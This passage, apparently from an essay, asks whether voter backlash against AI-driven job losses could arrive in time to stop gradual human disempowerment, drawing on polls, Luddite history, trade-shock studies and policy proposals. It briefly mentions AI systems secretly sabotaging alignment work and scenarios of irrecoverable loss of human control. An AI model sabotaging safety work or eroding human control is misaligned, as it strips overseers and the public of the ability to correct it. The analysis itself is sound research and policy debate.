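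Hall expects a backlash if unemployment rises by two points and people blame AI. He admits that this threshold is arbitrary, but he bases it on election results. Recent estimates suggest that when unemployment rises by one point, the president's party loses about one point of the vote. With two points less of the vote, Donald Trump could have lost the 2024 election. After a rise of five or six points, as in the Great Recession, Hall would expect a wipeout for the Republicans in 2028. Dario Amodei has warned of unemployment of 10–20%, and Hall thinks the estimates would no longer be useful at that level.

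But voters can punish a president without blaming AI. The economist Justin Wolfers (2002) found that voters in oil-producing American states tend to re-elect their governors when the world price of oil rises, which no governor controls. If voters treat AI job losses the same way, they will vote out whoever is in office, and the winner may have promised nothing about AI.

Hall also doubts that a jobless boom would play out like a recession. In a recession, output falls along with employment, and the rich lose money too. He thinks the New Deal, the American relief and reform programme of the 1930s, was possible partly because the Depression had hurt financiers as well as farmers and the unemployed. In a jobless boom, the most influential people would be getting richer, so they would have less reason to want a new settlement. The estimates of how unemployment moves votes come mostly from times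 when jobs and output rose and fell together, so they can't show whether growth would calm voters or make them angrier.

The closest precedent he offers is the Industrial Revolution. Workable institutions took most of a century to emerge, after the Chartist movement for working men's votes, the rise of socialist parties and trade unions, and several revolutions.

Hall expects a backlash over job losses to spread well beyond the people whom AI replaces, citing work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg. They argue that voters judge the national economy by people like themselves rather than by official figures. An electrician with plenty of work, for example, may turn against the government because his daughter can't find a first job.

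Five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. If job losses follow the same pattern, many voters in other states will know nobody who has lost work to AI, and the losses could go unnoticed there.

### The polls after September

Public attention to AI rose sharply in September 2026, four months after Hall wrote. Some later polls produced figures very different from his 1%, but mostly because the pollsters asked a different question.

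Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports which issue voters chose from a list as the country's biggest, and Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) covers the same question a month later. In October, the polling centre AP-NORC let people name several issues that mattered to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

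| Month in 2026 | Question | Named AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Biggest issue | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| July | Biggest issue | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| July | Biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| October | Among the most important issues for your vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

The jump to 35% therefore doesn't measure how much September changed people's minds. It does show that AI had become a common secondary concern, though well behind the Iran war at 64%. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue in polling by Blue Rose Research. Outranking guns and abortion doesn't take much support. In the July poll, only 2% of voters put gun rights first or second and 2% chose abortion, while climate change came out slightly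 ahead of AI.

In late September, 64% of American adults told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. The percentage of workers who feared that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

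So a politician who offered to protect workers from AI would have a large audience, but neither party had won it over. Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) reported that a September poll by the New York Times and Siena gave Republicans a small edge. In April, Fox News (2026) had found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. Voters who wanted to punish somebody for AI had no obvious party to choose.

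Unemployment was low, but voters still punished the president's party in the November 2026 midterms. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue, and most were worried about petrol and grocery prices (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters heavily preferred Democrats on the economy. Voters didn't need job losses or a belief that AI was to blame to turn against a government.

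The causes are hard to separate, as in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat with the support of people who opposed data centres in their community. CBS News (2026) found that he also led among voters who rated the economy badly, and many voters probably belonged to both groups.

The demands have become more radical since Hall counted the bills. In May he saw no sign that Bernie Sanders's ideas about AI would soon become a viable proposal. Sanders has since proposed a bill for public ownership of half of certain AI companies, and it is concrete and punitive enough to meet Hall's definition of a backlash.

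### Breaking machines

People who say that workers will resist AI often mention the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery from 1811. The movement began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who smashed knitting frames, a type of machine more than two centuries old. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and who hired untrained workers at low pay. In Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand attacked new machines that did the trimming. Jedlička describes the Luddites as protesting against power looms, which is true of those in Lancashire.

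The war with Napoleon had closed export markets and bad harvests had made bread expensive, which perhaps contributed more to the Luddites' poverty than machines did. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because workers often used it to put pressure on an employer and didn't necessarily hate the machines. They knew which employers had cut their pay, so they could choose their targets fairly well, but breaking frames could not reopen export markets.

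The Swing Riots, which began in 1830, targeted a machine more directly. English farm labourers had earned much of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and threshing machines took that work away. The rioters destroyed nearly 400 of the machines, burned barns and demanded higher wages.

Historians have blamed the riots on machines, bad weather, meagre poor relief and the fencing-off of common land. To find out how much the machines mattered, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements to find farms with threshing machines. Parishes with more machines had more riots.

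That pattern alone could mislead, since farmers might have bought machines where they already got on badly with their workers. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by how much heavy soil they had. Heavy soil suits wheat, which made threshing machines more worthwhile, but it has no obvious connection with how well farmers and workers got on. This comparison also suggested that the machines were an important cause of unrest. Their effect was smaller where workers could find other jobs and larger where they had lost the use of common land.

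Both groups could see what they were fighting. A threshing machine stood in a particular farmer's barn and did a job that labourers had done the winter before. AI software takes over parts of many jobs at once, and an office worker who misses a promotion may never know whether the reason was the software, a hiring freeze or a poor sales year.

Although the labourers blamed the right cause, they didn't get a remedy that suited their problem. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. But the 1832 reform gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

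### Imports, robots and votes

The best modern evidence on job loss and voting comes from the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports after about 2000. Economists estimate that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. That is roughly 1.5% of the labour force, less than Hall's two points, but the losses were concentrated in towns that made goods such as furniture and clothing.

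In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared areas whose industries faced more Chinese competition with areas that faced less. They measured China's growing competitiveness by its exports to other rich countries, to avoid mistaking an American industry's own decline for the effect of imports. Harder-hit areas moved towards Republicans in presidential elections. In elections to Congress, similar economic losses pushed areas in opposite directions. Mostly white areas became more likely to choose a conservative Republican, while areas where most people belonged to ethnic minorities became more likely to choose a liberal Democrat.

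Members of Congress seem to have identified the cause more precisely. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) studied House votes from 1990 to 2010 and found that members whose districts lost more to Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills but didn't change how they voted on anything else. These members won re-election about as often as their colleagues. This gives the visibility argument some support, because politicians noticed a local loss and responded to its cause without waiting for voters to remove them. But a factory owner who loses orders to a Chinese competitor usually knows it, and losses to AI may be harder to trace.

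The 2016 vote for Brexit was much less well targeted at the cause of the losses. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union. Leave's share was about two percentage points higher in a region one standard deviation more exposed, a fairly typical gap between regions. The EU sets its members' tariffs, so leaving did let Britain set its own, but many leading Leave campaigners promised freer trade, which would not have kept Chinese goods out.

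Robots are a closer comparison with AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that between 1990 and 2007, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of American adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that in the 2016 presidential election, Trump gained more support in areas where industries had installed more robots, even after accounting for trade and other explanations. They calculated that if exposure to robots had not grown in the preceding years, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency.

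Autor and his colleagues had made the same calculation for Chinese imports and found that slower import growth would have flipped the same three states. Both results can be right because Trump won those states by about 78,000 votes combined, and almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided the election. The calculations make the effect of robots look larger than it was. The underlying shift in votes is more informative, and it favored a candidate who campaigned against trade deals and immigration and hardly mentioned robots.

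Much the same happened in western Europe. Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They used each person's age, sex, education and region to estimate what job that person would probably have had before most of the robots arrived. They didn't use current jobs because a man who had lost factory work to a robot and now drove a taxi would seem unaffected. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they combined this estimate with how quickly the person's country was installing them. People with higher exposure were more likely to support parties of the radical right, which mostly campaign on immigration and national identity.

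These voting studies can't show what voters were thinking, but surveys give more direct evidence. Nicole Wu (2022) found that American workers at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, after she adjusted for the usual explanations of these views. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) gave people stories about a factory that laid off its workers, varying only the reason. Across the stories, people's demands for government action leaned heavily towards trade protection. Support for compensating the workers increased only when the reason was bad management.

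That result suggests that people ask for a remedy only when they think somebody has done wrong. The heads of AI companies are famous, and several have publicly predicted that their products will replace workers, whereas few voters could have named a company that made industrial robots. Hall quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who sees distrust of elites turning into anger at "AI billionaires". People may therefore blame AI more readily than they blamed robots, and sometimes for layoffs it didn't cause.

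### Who would organise

Jedlička complains that in gradual scenarios, each loss of human influence makes the next one easier and almost nothing counteracts the decline. He notes that in Kulveit and colleagues' version, security forces equipped with AI would prevent a possible revolution.

Jedlička expects at least an attempt at revolt and argues that it could come early. If a bank's customers expect it to fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over their work may restrict it before it can. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in politics caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. If he is right, people could revolt before wages fall.

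About 11,500 Hollywood screenwriters in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, which had taken very little of their work by then. They won rules that bar studios from treating AI-written text as a writer's source material or requiring writers to use AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals like them may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

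But the writers had a union, a small number of large employers, and work that the studios couldn't yet do without. A graduate who can't find a job has no employer to strike against. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people like her often fail to organise even when their total losses are large. Suppose a new rule brings ten AI companies $100 million each and costs 100 million people $20 each. The public loses $2 billion, twice what the companies gain. Each company will still pay for lobbyists because it has so much at stake, but few people will give up an evening to save $20.

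Unemployment can also make people less political. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, nearly the whole village lost its work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel moved researchers in to study the effects, and they found more resignation than anger. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and political organisations lost members.

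People who lose their jobs but remain comfortable may protest even less. Jedlička expects hostile camps to form if governments do not deal with the losses through redistribution, protected jobs or similar measures. His objection is therefore stronger against stories in which people suffer than against Critch's, in which workers leave with generous packages. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the industry because their living depends on it. Households with much of their savings in AI shares might well join them.

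However, people who remain financially comfortable might still protest. Thomas Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time in three rich democracies and found that support for the populist right came mainly from people who felt they were slipping relative to others, not from those who had become poor. A reader who commented on Hall's essay expected something similar from AI, because professionals depend on their work for status as well as money. Relative disempowerment is therefore more likely to provoke a reaction than we would expect from household budgets alone. But the people Kurer studied did not necessarily blame technology for their decline.

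Some resistance to AI never becomes a political demand. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a June survey of 1,005 American workers by the company Software Finder. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back. A software company's survey is weak evidence of how common this resistance is. If it is common, it could slow automation in individual offices without producing a proposal for legislators to vote on.

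Lichtenberg also reports an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, which found slower wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily but no loss of jobs. If employers take the gains from AI through slower wage growth rather than job cuts, workers could lose a good deal of money without unemployment moving towards Hall's threshold.

A calm public isn't strong evidence that protest won't come, because small differences between people can determine whether it spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd of 100. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who would have joined after one waits for two instead, the riot stops at one person, even though the two crowds have such similar opinions that a pollster could hardly have told them apart.

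Protest may also vary widely between countries. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in the West. Strict limits in one country could push some of the industry to another where people want it.

### What economists expect

Hall's threshold matters only if unemployment reaches it. Hall summarises a survey of economists by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Overall, the economists expect unemployment of around 5%. Even in a scenario with rapid AI progress, they expect 6% in both 2030 and 2050, with youth unemployment inside its historical range. They expect labour force participation to fall further, but they disagree widely about how far, with forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress ranging from roughly 45% to 65% of adults.

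Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the same institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average they gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by mid-2022, and it scored 50%.

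These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, while predictions of job losses have more often been too high. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. Amodei has also retreated from his warnings about mass job losses, according to Lichtenberg.

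The 6% figure is less vulnerable than the 5% figure to the usual mistake of underestimating AI progress, because it already assumes rapid progress. The economists disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about whether AI would become that capable. But the 6% figure could still be too low if AI improves faster than the scenario allows, and the record of past forecasts makes that a serious possibility.

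The economists could also be right about unemployment, and the unemployment rate could still give little warning. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, so 6% would only just reach Hall's threshold. If it reached 6% in 2050 with labour force participation at 45%, about 42% of adults would have jobs, compared with 59% now. Ageing would account for some of the fall, but a population of the same size would have only about seven workers for every ten it has today.

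## Whether a visible warning could still be acted on

The fifth premise of the visibility argument is that the remedy comes in time and works. Voters can see their wages fall, blame AI and elect people who promise a remedy, and still get it too late. In November 2026 American voters voted against the data-centre industry in 40 of 41 local votes, but refusing a building permit is much easier than taking back control of companies that a whole country depends on.

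### Why a response might be easy

Davidson would put off most work on gradual disempowerment because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have AI to help them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he adds that the AI itself may improve quickly. He expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. These systems will think more than 100 times as fast as people and will have years to work because the decline is slow. If they start out fairly trustworthy, they will help build more trustworthy successors, which will do the same. AI that only partly serves people might therefore not last long enough to cause a slow disaster.

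He allows for exceptions. The systems might secretly sabotage the work, but then the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. They might also not care about the work, but he thinks people would probably notice.

Davidson also thinks that few people would have to agree on a response, because two countries and a small number of companies lead in AI, and a few dozen people control them. Any of these people might gain by breaking an agreement once, but they will deal with one another for years and can punish whoever breaks it, so cooperation can be stable. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, all humans losing power is a tenth as likely as a few people holding nearly all of it.

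Carl Shulman had made a similar case in 2021, in the comments under Critch's production web story. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, of a world total of about $130 trillion. Shulman argued that these powers regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest at least about mass death, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were going to die. Their governments could then force a slowdown, because they are few enough to strike a bargain and rich enough to bear a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else.

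Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which leaders do to save themselves, rather than to limiting climate change, which mostly helps other people. He conceded that the balance could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

Both arguments are about powerful people protecting themselves, whereas falling wages mostly hurt everyone else. The few dozen people who control AI could respond in time to save their own positions, and the fifth premise would still be false for the rest of the population. Shulman's argument is convincing if leaders expect to die, but a president who expects to stay rich and in office has no comparable reason to slow anything down.

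### Steps too small for a summit

Critch asked Shulman how sure he was that America and China wouldn't race to the bottom. Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over technology until humanity died out without anyone intending it. Shulman answered that the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to imagine competition between company boards causing the disaster while each AI system served its owner reasonably well.

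In a later comment, Critch explained why leaders might never meet to stop the decline. Suppose two countries have cultures that both favor preserving human values. In one country, a faction that cares more about efficient business emerges and makes the country slightly more productive. Each change is too subtle to get the two countries' leaders to negotiate. By the time the second country's leaders feel threatened, the first country's leaders are too weak to restrain the faction, so the second country's leaders let a similar one grow.

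If people gave up 2% of their remaining influence every year, no single year's loss would justify an emergency summit, but they would have about half of it left after 35 years and 13% after a century. But an honest adviser could do the same calculation, so leaders who asked where the losses were heading would get the answer early. This seems to be the best reply on Shulman's behalf.

But an accurate forecast isn't always enough. The United Nations' climate panel published its first report in 1990, and the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide than it did then. Governments did much better with the chemicals that destroy ozone. They agreed to limit these chemicals in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible.

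AI resembles both cases. Few companies build the leading systems, as with the chemicals, but almost every business can gain from using them, as with fossil fuels. Leaders could probably agree more easily on limits for the builders than for the users, and more easily now than after many more companies learn to build such systems.

### When people ask for a shutdown

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a variant of the production web story, version 1c, in which people notice what is happening and demand a remedy. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies' trade. Governments then demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives, and how those objectives benefit society.

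Some countries demand less of companies, so companies move there, and those countries' output, exports and supply of goods to citizens all boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Eventually some people ask officials to shut the production web down and return to an economy centred on humans. Governments do nothing, because they would have to fight a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

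This version is more plausible than one in which the companies simply have better weapons, because many people depend on the companies. If 3 million households in a country wanted a shutdown and 7 million got their food, medicine and pensions from the automated companies, closing the companies within a year would be a catastrophe for the 7 million, and they would resist it.

Critch doesn't consider closing the companies more slowly. A government could cut their output by 5% of its original level each year while it rebuilt human-run farms and factories. Nobody would have to starve, but the programme would take 20 years, which is five American presidential terms, and any new president could cancel it.

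The contest between strict and lax countries has a precedent in company taxes. As countries competed for investment, the average global corporate tax rate fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 24% in 2020. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15%. Governments can therefore stop a race to the bottom, as Shulman expects, though it took them four decades. He also expects the great powers to suppress havens for unregulated AI, but in the tax case the United States, the most powerful country, later obtained an exemption for its own companies.

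Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps because, if only some countries give up its economic benefits, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. They also worry that, within each country, companies that profit from replacing people could spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, win looser rules, and then have more profit to spend the same way.

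Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an example. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. The smoking rate still fell by about half in those 45 years, and Americans could vote and strike throughout. People who are losing their place in the economy might not be able to wait that long, because governments would need their taxes and military service less and less.

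### Two timelines

How much these obstacles matter depends on the time between the first clear warning and the loss of leverage. Suppose machines in two countries can do all work after 20 years.

In the early-warning country, real wages start to fall in year 5. By then machines have taken over much of the office work, but people still run the ports, power lines and hospitals. Until about year 17 they could bring the country to a halt, which leaves about 12 years for a response.

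In the country where the warning comes late, wages rise until year 18 and then collapse, as they do in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. By then machines do nearly all the essential work, so people have at most two years to act on the warning.

Some reforms and emergency measures give an idea of what governments can do in 12 years or in two, though their starting dates are partly a matter of judgement.

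| Response | Alarm, campaign or proposal | Law or treaty | In effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pandemic payments | March 2020 | March 2020 | April 2020 | 1 month |
| Ozone treaty | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 4 years |
| European data protection law (GDPR) | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 | 6 years |
| Monthly Social Security pensions | 1933 | 1935 | 1940 | 7 years |
| Break-up of Standard Oil | about 1884 | 1890 | 1911 | 27 years |

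The early-warning country has time for every response in the table except one like the break-up of Standard Oil, which unfortunately is the closest to what it might need. The late-warning country has time only for something like the pandemic payments. A government can send people money within weeks, but changing who controls large companies takes years of litigation or new institutions. So if the warning came late, the government would probably give people an income and leave control of the companies unchanged.

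An early warning would be hard to act on, because the first people to lose pay are those whose work machines can already do, and striking would give them little leverage. Dockers and electricians could strike on their behalf, but their own wages may be rising, and American law has restricted strikes against other workers' employers since 1947. Workers with leverage have used it mainly for themselves. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years and, a few months later, limits on automated equipment, but young programmers who couldn't find jobs gained nothing.

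Workers can also overestimate their leverage. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike kept most flights running. The government needed roughly ten years to return to normal staffing, even though it wanted to replace the controllers and knew how to train new ones.

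Rebuilding skills could be harder after AI has done the work for a generation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", after which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to use the AI that no institution would rationally choose to do it. Until then, institutions can still find the money and people to rebuild. The paper leaves open where the threshold lies, so the idea can't yet be used to predict when people would run out of time.

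Twenty years may also be too long an estimate. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that "gradual" is relative. He cites Benjamin Todd's summary that the process could take five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes a researcher who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, but human extinction only after 10 to 20. If the early-warning country had ten years instead of 20, its time to respond would shrink from 12 years to six, which is barely enough time for another law like the GDPR.

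These figures are guesses, and they differ partly because there is no agreed test for when people have passed such a point. But Mowshowitz's main point about timing is that people's leverage lasts only as long as others need their work, and that doesn't depend on the figures.

### A simulation in which time runs out in 2027

In 2026 one writer tried to calculate whether democracies could respond in time. In the resulting simulation, rising unemployment makes people aware of the problem after a delay of about 18 months. Legislation follows about two and a half years later. Meanwhile AI companies gain influence over the politicians and regulators who write and enforce the rules, so that

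effective response = strength of the law × (1 − political capture)

If a law would remove half of the leading AI companies' advantage, but they have captured 85% of the system that enforces it, the law removes only 7.5% of that advantage (0.5 × 0.15). A legislature could therefore pass many bills with little result. In every scenario, this effective response is below 8% by the time the companies hold 60% of power, which happens between 2031 and 2041. The last chance to change course comes in about 2027.

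The evidence for these numbers is thin. The assumed delay before legislation is based on two examples, four years for GDPR and six for the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890. It is shorter than both, and neither figure includes the time before the law had much effect. Correcting this would make the simulation's results worse. But the pandemic payments suggest that a frightened Congress can act in weeks.

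Political capture is the weakest part. The simulation bases it on the growth in lobbying, including a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's spending, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would spend about $30 billion a year by 2029, nearly seven times what all companies and groups spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Growth this fast from such a small base can't continue for long, and money doesn't reliably buy results, as the data-centre industry found in November.

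The simulation also assumes that people become alarmed only after they see unemployment, but the data-centre votes contradict this. The writer admits the dates could be off by three to five years, a large error for a window that supposedly closes next year.

A better argument appears alongside the simulation and doesn't depend on it. Americans who fought past monopolies organised while they still had leverage over them. With AI, the job losses that alert people also take away their ability to strike. This argument fits the late-warning country well but the early-warning country less well, because most people there still have work that others need when the first wages fall.

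The writer knew of no case in which people had checked concentrated economic power after losing most of their own leverage, and asked for examples. America's elderly in the 1930s come fairly close. In 1933, Francis Townsend began a campaign for a pension of $200 a month for everyone over 60, and about 2 million people joined his clubs. They couldn't strike because they had no jobs, but they could vote, and their pressure helped bring about Social Security in 1935, though with much smaller pensions. But they were asking a government for income rather than trying to take control of companies, and the government still needed their children to work.

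### Acting before wages fall

Legislators can act before a collapse. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, finds that the politics of AI goes beyond compensating people for losses and includes measures such as training them for expected changes. The study describes an older view in which automation first destroys jobs and politicians then argue over how to compensate people.

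In April, Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that many of OpenAI's ideas, such as a national wealth fund, would become politically viable only after severe disruption. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that by October, members of Congress had introduced a series of bills to prepare for AI job losses. Brookings (2026), a think tank, called the proposals so far "a soup, not a plan".

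Introducing a bill is easier than carrying out a reform. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the workers' rights group NELP, points out that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements to unemployment insurance since 1980. In many states the system still can't do its job, despite 46 years of warnings.

One way to shorten the delay is to pass a law now that takes effect automatically when some figure crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", but doesn't define them. Senator Ron Wyden's bill sets a threshold of 8.5% unemployment, at which unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

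That is a high threshold. American unemployment has passed 8.5% in only four downturns since 1948. Like Anthropic's tiers, the threshold would miss people who lose their jobs and then retire or stop looking for work.

Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax and jobs programme that would start earlier. Large AI companies would pay a tax based on the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever was worth more, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment. Because the tax and the programme would already be running, the government wouldn't have to build them during a crisis. But the programme would grow too slowly if unemployment didn't reflect the loss of work.

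Anthropic notes that a 1970 US programme automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but that its triggers can fire late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions as well. Economists who simulated several common proposals for better triggers found that the triggers would have cost almost nothing extra, but that Congress's improvised extensions in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 compared well with them. The main argument for an AI trigger is therefore that Congress might not improvise so well when output is booming.

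A trigger could also use figures that change before unemployment does. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations use its Claude models and for what, and wants governments to require reports from AI companies and the firms that use AI. If insurance companies began to hand whole claims to AI, such data might show it months before anyone lost a job. Anthropic admits that one company's data is incomplete. AI companies reporting on themselves would also have a reason to describe their products as assisting workers rather than replacing them.

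Anthropic therefore also proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy, test how well institutions would cope, and say when a policy response is needed. It compares the unit with the Council of Economic Advisers, which the United States created after the Second World War. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, are pressing for better data, so this may be one of the easier proposals to pass.

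These measures all track work, but people could lose control without much change in employment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring control more directly. Statisticians could estimate AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, what fraction of major company decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They could also track how complicated new laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

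Mowshowitz objects that measuring a problem doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. An automatic rule tied to the measurement would partly answer him. For example, a company whose AI systems spent more than a set amount unsupervised might have to start requiring human approval. But Mowshowitz doubts that such approval would mean much if the humans didn't understand the decisions and risked being replaced whenever they slowed things down. *Policy myopia* raises a related concern, that formal channels for objections could make institutions look accountable and so help them delegate even more.

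The most useful automatic rule would slow automation, because that would give every other response more time. Anthropic would support government rules to manage the pace of job losses if disruption reached the level it associates with 10% unemployment. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors.

Congress might not let such a rule operate. A 1997 law automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, whenever spending grew too fast. After doctors objected, Congress overrode the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, then abolished the formula. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and Congress has kept that rule with only small changes, but automatic payments have millions of voters to defend them. An automatic brake on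 AI would restrain companies just when they were earning the most, giving them a strong reason to ask Congress for an exception.
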